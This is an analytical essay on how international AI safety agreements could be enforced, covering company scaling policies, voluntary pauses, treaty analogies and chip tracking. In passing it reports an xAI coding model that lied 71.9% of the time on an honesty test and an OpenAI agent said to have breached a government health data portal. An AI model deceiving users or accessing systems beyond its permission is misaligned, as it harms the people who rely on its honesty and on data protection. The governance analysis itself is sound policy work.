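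Penalties will not deter a developer that expects breaking the agreement to make it too powerful to punish, so inspectors have to check the training run before it starts.

### A pledge that depends on being ahead

Without an enforcer, the leading developers will follow a shared agreement only if they choose to. Anthropic promised in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

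Anthropic's old promise was already conditional. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and a later version let it do so whenever a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. In their account, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could weaken if others didn't match them, but under version 3.0 it starts with weaker ones and adds to them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

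Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets out what the company will do in three situations. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table covers a situation the policy leaves open.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
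|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
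| A careless competitor is level with it or close behind | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. But the case it leaves open, where it has no significant lead, may be the usual one. Dario Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

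Anthropic says it made the change because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy also gave the company a motive to underrate its models' capabilities. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it.

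Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about such limits is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow, though they think the company is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also welcomes the honesty but argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination between companies harder. Both judgments seem right. Anthropic's reasoning follows the ordinary logic of free-riding, and few companies would do better in its place. But a competitor deciding whether to stop can't rely much on a promise that the company making it can rewrite.

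Other leading developers have kept their rules but interpreted them in their own favor. Gallagher, who works with the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, describes how xAI promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying the limit didn't apply to coding models. When OpenAI released a model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, critics said its framework required further safeguards. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. Nobody outside the companies had the authority to settle either dispute.

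### Pauses that nobody ordered

The leading developers have also slowed their work when no rule required it. After the Hugging Face accident in July 2026, OpenAI paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these were good first steps but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

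On 30 November Anthropic went further. Scripps News reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It moved technical staff to safety work and began setting up computing systems that would make its models harder to steal. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to do research on future models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented these measures as voluntary first steps towards laws he wants for the whole industry, including a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days.

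*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate how much each step would delay the arrival of dangerous systems.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

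In the same model, delaying the training run by six weeks pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low and stresses that all the figures are very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, the delay is the least important of the measures, although it drew the most attention. The extra weeks could still be valuable if Anthropic uses them to protect the model from theft.

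OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of self-restraint, because it followed a public accident and carrying on would have been hard to defend. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because the company said no incident had prompted it and announced it 11 days after listing on the stock market, when investors were watching closely. In June, according to Rambler's *Anthropic призвала сделать паузу в разработке нейросетей и ИИ-моделей*, the company had argued that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing except a change of leader, but by November it was willing to lose at least a little ground to competitors.

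But both companies chose when to stop and for how long, and nothing held back their rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Voluntary pauses show that a leader will sometimes accept a few weeks' delay, but not that it would give up its lead.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

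The leaders have also asked for rules that would bind everyone, which raises the opposite suspicion, that safety rules might bind A in theory but hurt its smaller rivals more. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar point in criticizing Amodei's essay, according to Freedom Bunker. He argued that rules aimed at companies that can afford large legal teams let the incumbents write the rules and shut others out. The newsletter AI Central likewise argues that turning the White House accord into law would cost the leading companies little, because they already have the internal teams, auditors and board committees it describes, while smaller developers would have to build all of this from nothing.

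AI Central also claims that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the leaders' safety campaign as a "moat strategy" to lock out competitors, but his reported remarks were more limited. CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him saying that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He gave this as a personal opinion and didn't name a company. He was warning about barriers the companies might obtain, not ones they already had. A month earlier, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

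The companies answer that the rules they support spare small firms. Anthropic's policy says that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. Lawfare reports that Amodei points to SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply certain provisions only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500m. Startups dispute that this threshold frees them from the burden, according to Lawfare. OpenAI has argued that elected governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in June.

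A threshold helps the smallest companies but does nothing for a developer just above it. If compliance costs every covered developer $50m a year, A pays 0.08% of its revenue, D pays 1%, and a company with revenue of $600m pays more than 8%. Identical rules can therefore favour the leader even when nobody intends it. A common fund that pays for audits would remove much of this advantage without letting small but dangerous developers skip them.

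The charge is less convincing against rules that slow the leader most. Amodei's compulsory wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so the leading developer would lose time while others caught up. Critics can still object that the leaders shouldn't write the details. A leader's support for a rule is a reason to check which developers it burdens, but doesn't show that the rule is bad.

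### Five states that may keep their bombs

Some international agreements exempt the strongest parties from rules that bind the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the IAEA. The five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and gives inspectors no power to check their arsenals.

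This bargain made nearly universal membership possible. South Africa, for instance, joined in 1991 after dismantling its six bombs. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries relied on American protection or found the bomb too expensive. But it let inspectors into member countries, which would otherwise have had to guess at one another's intentions.

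The exemption also had drawbacks. India rejected the division between states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, and later built its own. Pakistan and Israel also stayed outside the treaty and acquired nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration with the five exempt states, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly because the two largest powers agreed to cut theirs.

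The United States gave up a small part of its exemption. West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would burden their civil nuclear industries while American competitors escaped them. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil facilities to IAEA inspection, and the other four nuclear-weapon states eventually made similar offers. A leading AI developer could accept the same audits as its smaller rivals even if it had more privileges in other areas.

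### What the veto bought

The Security Council veto is a different kind of exemption. The UN Charter forbids the council's five permanent members, like all other countries, to attack other countries, but each of the five can block any penalty against itself. In February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion. Eleven of the council's 15 members had voted for the resolution and three had abstained. The General Assembly condemned the invasion the following week by 141 votes to 5, but it can't impose binding sanctions. Permanent members also use the veto to shield their allies, as Russia did for Syria.

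In return, the veto helped keep the great powers inside the organisation. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany, Japan and Italy left it in the 1930s. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, the great powers made clear that there would be no Charter without a veto. The council has sometimes enforced rules effectively when all five permanent members agreed or abstained, as in 1990, when it authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

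Suppose an AI safety agreement halves the risk from every developer it fully binds. Suppose also that developer A accepts the rules but nobody can penalise it, so it cuts its own risk by only a quarter.

| Arrangement | Total risk, starting from 100 |
|---|---|
| All four developers fully bound | 50 |
| A accepts the rules but can veto penalties against itself | 60 |
| A exempt from the rules | 70 |
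| A refuses to join and the others won't sign without it | 100 |

Either exemption is better than no agreement. But if B, C and D would sign without A, exempting A from the rules gains nothing, since the total is 70 either way. A group should therefore offer an exemption only if it believes that A would refuse to sign without one and that A's refusal would keep others out. A has an incentive to exaggerate its willingness to refuse.

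Exempting the leading developer from the safety rules is probably harder to justify for AI than a similar exemption was for nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation has helped deter the nuclear powers from using their bombs, but it would not prevent an accident in the leading developer's laboratory. A veto over penalties, like the one the United States and China would have under the MIRI draft treaty, is easier to defend than an exemption from the rules.

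### Keeping the leader answerable

Recusal, which stops a party from voting on its own case, is the simplest safeguard. The UN Charter requires a country involved in a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when the council votes on enforcement, where abstaining would matter most. World Trade Organization rules go further and normally bar citizens of the countries in a dispute from judging it.

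The WTO shows that shared rules can constrain a powerful member, but also that such a member can weaken their enforcement. In 2003 the WTO ruled against American tariffs on steel. The European Union threatened to retaliate against about $2.2bn of American exports, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs. But the United States later refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI agreement should therefore appoint judges automatically unless a large majority objects. Otherwise, a leading developer that can't vote on its own case could still block the appointment of judges to hear it.

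The agreement could also set stricter duties for the leader. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead is a voluntary example. Stricter duties make sense because the leader can do more harm and has more time to spare, but they make cheating more attractive. In the earlier example, raising A's cost of complying from $400m to $600m raises its net gain from cheating to $1.1bn, which is more than the EU ceiling can deter. A would also be slightly better off outside the agreement, because the $700m it gets from membership wouldn't cover both the $600m cost of complying and the risk of a mistaken $1.8bn fine.

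Outside audits can solve both problems if they are accurate. Suppose auditors with full access to A's systems raise the chance of fining a cheat to 76% and halve the rate of mistaken fines to 3%. A fine at the ceiling then deters cheating that would gain A up to about $1.3bn, and A is $46m better off inside the agreement than outside. Better audits should therefore come before stricter duties. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe.

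Giving votes to weaker parties helps most at the start of a case. If any two of B, C and D could order an inspection of A, A couldn't block it by refusing to investigate itself. An independent panel should still decide the verdict. B, C and D might order inspections just to slow A down, so the agreement could make them pay for any inspection that found nothing.

None of these safeguards forces A to obey, and the government best placed to do so may regard A as a national champion.

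### How to find out

The parties to an agreement could test how likely auditors are to catch the leader breaking the rules. With each developer's consent, a few of its employees would stage mock breaches, such as an undeclared training run, without telling the auditors when or where. The share the auditors found would give a rough estimate of how many real breaches they catch, and their false alarms would show how often they accuse a developer that has followed the rules. If they found 60% of the mock breaches at C but only 20% at A, the same rules would be enforced much less effectively at A.

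Mock breaches can't test whether anyone would dare to punish A. American authorities have at least been willing to investigate the leaders. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic one day after they signed the White House accord. The clearest test would be two similar breaches, one by a leader and one by a smaller developer. If the European Commission restricted both companies' models and the leader complied despite US government objections, that would be strong evidence that an outside enforcer can hold the most capable developers to the same rules.

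An earlier test of self-restraint is due in January 2027. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei has promised to extend the training delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then. Extending it while competitors moved ahead would be much more convincing evidence of restraint than the first six weeks. If training resumes on schedule, outsiders will learn little unless an independent evaluator publishes whether Anthropic finished the security work the delay was for.

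## Whether the leading developers have the means to enforce

Even a developer that follows every rule may be unable to enforce the rules on its rivals. Enforcement requires leverage over them and information about what they are doing, and building the best model provides only a little of each.

| Party | Capability | Leverage over developers | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Among the highest | Access to their own models | Their own work and rivals' released models |
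| Google | Among the highest | Access to its models, chips and cloud computing | The same, plus how much computing its cloud customers use |
| Nvidia | Builds models, though not the leading ones | Supply of chips | Who buys its chips, and where some of them run |
| TSMC, ASML | None | Production of chips and of the machines that print them | How many chips or machines they make |
| United States | Hosts the leading developers | Export controls, sanctions, courts | Company records, intelligence |
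| China | Hosts the closest followers | Authority over its own developers, exports of rare earths | Company records, intelligence |

Google has more leverage than most model developers, mainly because it also supplies computing power to other companies, including Anthropic. If it sold that business, it would have much less power over its rivals, even though its models would be just as good.

### What one company can do to another

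Developers can test one another's models if both sides agree. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of cross-testing, which can reveal dangers that a laboratory's own staff overlook. But either company could have refused, and tests of released models can't reveal a training run that a rival keeps secret.

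Developers can also exchange warnings. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as covering weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security flaws, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The sharing is voluntary and mostly concerns dangers that the members have in common, and no member is required to report that another has broken a promise.

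A developer can also accuse a rival in public. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies have used the Forum to detect Chinese companies that copy their models through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as companies that did this, and OpenAI warned Congress about DeepSeek. Competitors can therefore watch others together when they want to, but in this case they were protecting their own income, since US officials estimate that the copying costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year. There is little public sign that the three companies watch one another's safety promises as closely.

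A developer can penalize a rival by refusing to deal with it. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service, though it said it would still allow access for safety testing. OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-5, within days. A developer can usually manage without a competitor's model, so this penalty is weak unless the competitor also supplies its computing power. Antitrust law makes it risky for several developers to refuse together.

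### What takes a state or a supplier

A company can't search a rival's data centre, stop its chips at the border or freeze its bank account, but a state can do all three within its own territory. The United States can also restrict chip sales far beyond its borders, because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on American technology.

American controls used to focus on shipments of chips, so a Chinese developer could rent the same chips in a foreign data centre. The US Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The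 Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts renting them to such companies.

The Commerce Department can also impose economic sanctions by adding companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. On 23 November it added seven, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company that investigators suspected of passing restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a slow process. Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when lawyers for Nvidia, its chip supplier, contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

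Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the landlord of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre, a private company, ended Megaspeed's contract in April, seven months before the sanctions. That took away 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to run roughly 68,000 H100s. Whatever its reasons, the landlord had a power to withdraw capacity that no AI laboratory had.

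Nvidia has similar power over its customers. It has verbally told foreign cloud companies that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China to get future deals, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Such restrictions seem to make chips scarce. A rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $600,000 internationally, but one reportedly sold for about $2.8m in China in October 2026. The price difference also means a smuggler could make up to $2.2m a rack.

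Leverage helps enforce an agreement only if its holder is willing to use it. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May 2026.

A more basic problem is that these controls target companies for where they are headquartered, not for unsafe behaviour. A Chinese developer that tests its models carefully loses access to the same chips as one that doesn't, so the controls give neither a reason to become safer. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could relax bans on whole countries if they could verify how exported chips were used. Access to chips would then be a reward for keeping the rules.

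### How inspectors would find a breach

To find a forbidden training run, inspectors first have to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, but a developer could spread a training run across many ordinary-looking buildings.

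A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing its reply, which includes a coded proof of the chip's identity. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The method has worked in a demonstration on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, a machine elsewhere could answer in its place.

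Nvidia's version is called Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will require foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install it, and will use it to check chips' identities and locations during inspections by US officials. Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery, but hasn't said what will happen to customers that refuse.

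Inspectors then need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre can log its work, and inspectors can rerun samples of it on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. At typical efficiency, an H100 takes roughly 700,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a breach in that month. They would also have to add up the unexplained hours across months, since a developer could spread the run over a year.

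Much of the technology for this isn't ready, but Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace it. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now if the host government let them in.

Whistleblowers could reveal sites that inspectors don't know about. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the fines collected. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to investigate a credible report within 60 days, and employers couldn't fire the person who made it. But the bill still needed House approval, and such a law would do little to protect someone inside another government's secret project.

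The table shows who holds the evidence that inspectors need.

| What inspectors need to know | Who can tell them or let them in |
|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Chip factories and designers |
| Who bought the chips and where they run | Chip sellers, customs agencies, cloud companies |
| What the chips are computing | The data centre's owner and the developer using it |
| What is inside a known site | The host government, which controls entry |
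| Whether hidden sites exist | Intelligence agencies, power companies, employees |
| How dangerous an unreleased model is | Its developer, and any evaluators the developer admits |

The most capable developer knows a lot about itself but little about the others. Sometimes the victim of an incident is the first to know about it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia, which has no leading AI developer, said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

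### Where enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be under control. They divide the work into three problems:

1. **Preventing escape.** Data centres under control must not be able to break the rules.
2. **Preventing uncontrolled acquisition.** New chips must go only to data centres under control.
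3. **Detecting hidden capacity.** Inspectors must find existing chips that are outside the system.

Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could solve the first two problems with enough access. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data centre as a last resort. Governments could halt production of new chips because it depends on a few companies, only three of which make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

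Hidden chips are much harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think they could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million.

Smaller hidden sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computing power below which a policy stops working. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling towers or large chillers, which stand out in satellite images beside a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one study, a computer program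 that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

Satellite detection therefore becomes unreliable below around 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this figure comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government trying to hide a site could conceal a larger one. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because there are many more of them. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for 100 H100s.

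Whether a site this small matters depends on the limit in the agreement. The next table shows roughly how long a site would take to reach three proposed limits, assuming that 10²⁴ FLOP takes 700,000 H100-hours.

| H100s at the site | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years | No |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not |
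| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years | Usually |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months | Yes |

The MIRI draft's limit can't be enforced by satellite, because a site that satellites would probably miss could reach it in a month. This helps explain why the draft requires parties to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and track chips from the factory. The American rule on rented computing applies at about 750 H100s and relies on data centres to check who owns their customers.

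Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that they focus most on preventing escape. But monitoring a country's declared data centres achieves little if the country can train a forbidden model elsewhere.

### How long a lead lasts

Small sites will become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Researchers led by Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today would take 10,000 in about 27 months and 1,000 in another 27. If the requirement halved every four months, it would fall to 10,000, where satellite detection starts to fail, in just over a year.

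*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering an agreement's limit when models achieve the same performance with less computing. But each reduction brings smaller sites under the rules, and inspectors struggle to find them.

Better algorithms don't necessarily end the leader's advantage, because the leader uses them too. Developer A might stay seven months ahead of B for years, but other developers would soon be able to build any dangerous model that A had built. Suppose that in January A builds the first model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that B, C and D are 7, 12 and 18 months behind. By July of the following year all four could build such a model, and more developers would follow. As the enforcer, A would have more developers to watch, and its lead would give it no extra means of watching them.

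Rankings can change within a year, so a duty based on rank might also pass to B when B had no inspectors and no business with D. Suppliers keep their position for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten think the chip supply chain is unlikely to become less concentrated in the coming years. But suppliers may weaken their leverage by using it, because a country that has to pay more than four times the normal price for chips has a strong reason to make its own.

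The leader does learn of new dangers first. If A warned the others as soon as it found a new hacking ability in its model, they would have up to seven months to repair their software before B's model could do the same. A duty to warn can pass easily to a new leader because it requires no power over anyone. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer legal protection for companies that share such information.

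### Developers outside the agreement

A developer outside the agreement hasn't promised to let anyone inspect it. A could do little more than test the outsider's released models and publish the results. The outsider could also use distillation to learn from A's products, which would shorten A's lead.

An industry body might not cover many developers at first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are considering modelling their planned standards body on the American regulator of brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays a report that the body would set standards for testing and incident reports, accredit auditors, and open by early 2027. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in its first assessments, though it could cover them later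 if their models became capable enough.

Expulsion is a more serious threat to brokers than it would be to AI developers. American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join their regulator, so expulsion can put them out of business. An AI developer could leave a voluntary body and keep operating.

Developers that release their models for anyone to download are especially hard to control, because nobody can recall the copies. Most models from Chinese laboratories are available this way, according to Hindustan Times. Enforcement against these developers has to come before the release, so it depends on their government or on whoever supplies their chips.

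Governments also control much of the information about outsiders. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a US–China incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. OpenAI couldn't get the same information by watching DeepSeek's products more closely.

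Countries without leading developers have some leverage too. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's proposal that EU members and countries such as India, Japan and Brazil open their combined markets only to companies that accept safety tests and independent audits. If D stayed outside the agreement and earned 40% of its $5bn revenue in those markets, exclusion would cost it $2bn a year. That is about 13 times $150m, the largest fine D could face under the EU AI Act as a provider of general-purpose models. The threat would be much less effective against a developer that gives its models away, and hardly effective at all against a secret military project.

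Controls on outsiders can also hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule immediately disrupts business for Israeli designers of advanced chips unless they already have American approval. Other countries will be harder to persuade to support a penalty as its effects spread more widely.

### Matching duties to means

The means of enforcement are spread across many parties, so the duties should be too.

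| Task | What the duty should follow | Who would do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of new dangers | Capability | Whichever developer is ahead |
| Tracking chips | Access to information | Chipmakers, sellers and cloud companies |
| Inspecting sites | Access to information | Independent inspectors, admitted by the host government |
| Judging a breach | None of the three | A panel with no stake in the result |
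| Sanctioning and rewarding | Leverage | Governments and suppliers |
| Paying | Wealth and risk | Developers, by a formula |

The first task is the only one best assigned by capability, though the leading developers' engineers could also help inspectors recognise a dangerous training run. In the four-developer example, A would warn the others about new dangers, while the companies that sold D its chips or rented it computing power would do much of the monitoring.

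Suppliers have a conflict of interest too, because they lose sales when they cut off a customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called his company's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had counted every chip there, according to Tom's Hardware. An agreement should therefore legally require suppliers to track their chips, let someone else check their figures, and compensate them for at least part of the business they lose through sanctions.

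Governments could test this division of work with a search exercise. A few governments would each hide sites with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips on their own territory, and the others would try to find them. Suppliers should have the largest monitoring duties if sales records revealed most of the small sites, and states should have them if intelligence agencies found those sites first.

Records of real cases would also help. If most early reports of serious breaches came from competing developers, there would be a stronger case for giving them a larger role.

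Researchers could use the November rule to test leverage by comparing Chinese developers that lost rented computing with similar ones that had relied on chips at home. If both groups kept releasing better models at the same pace, cutting off computing would be a much weaker sanction than it appears, and an agreement would need to rely more on access to markets.
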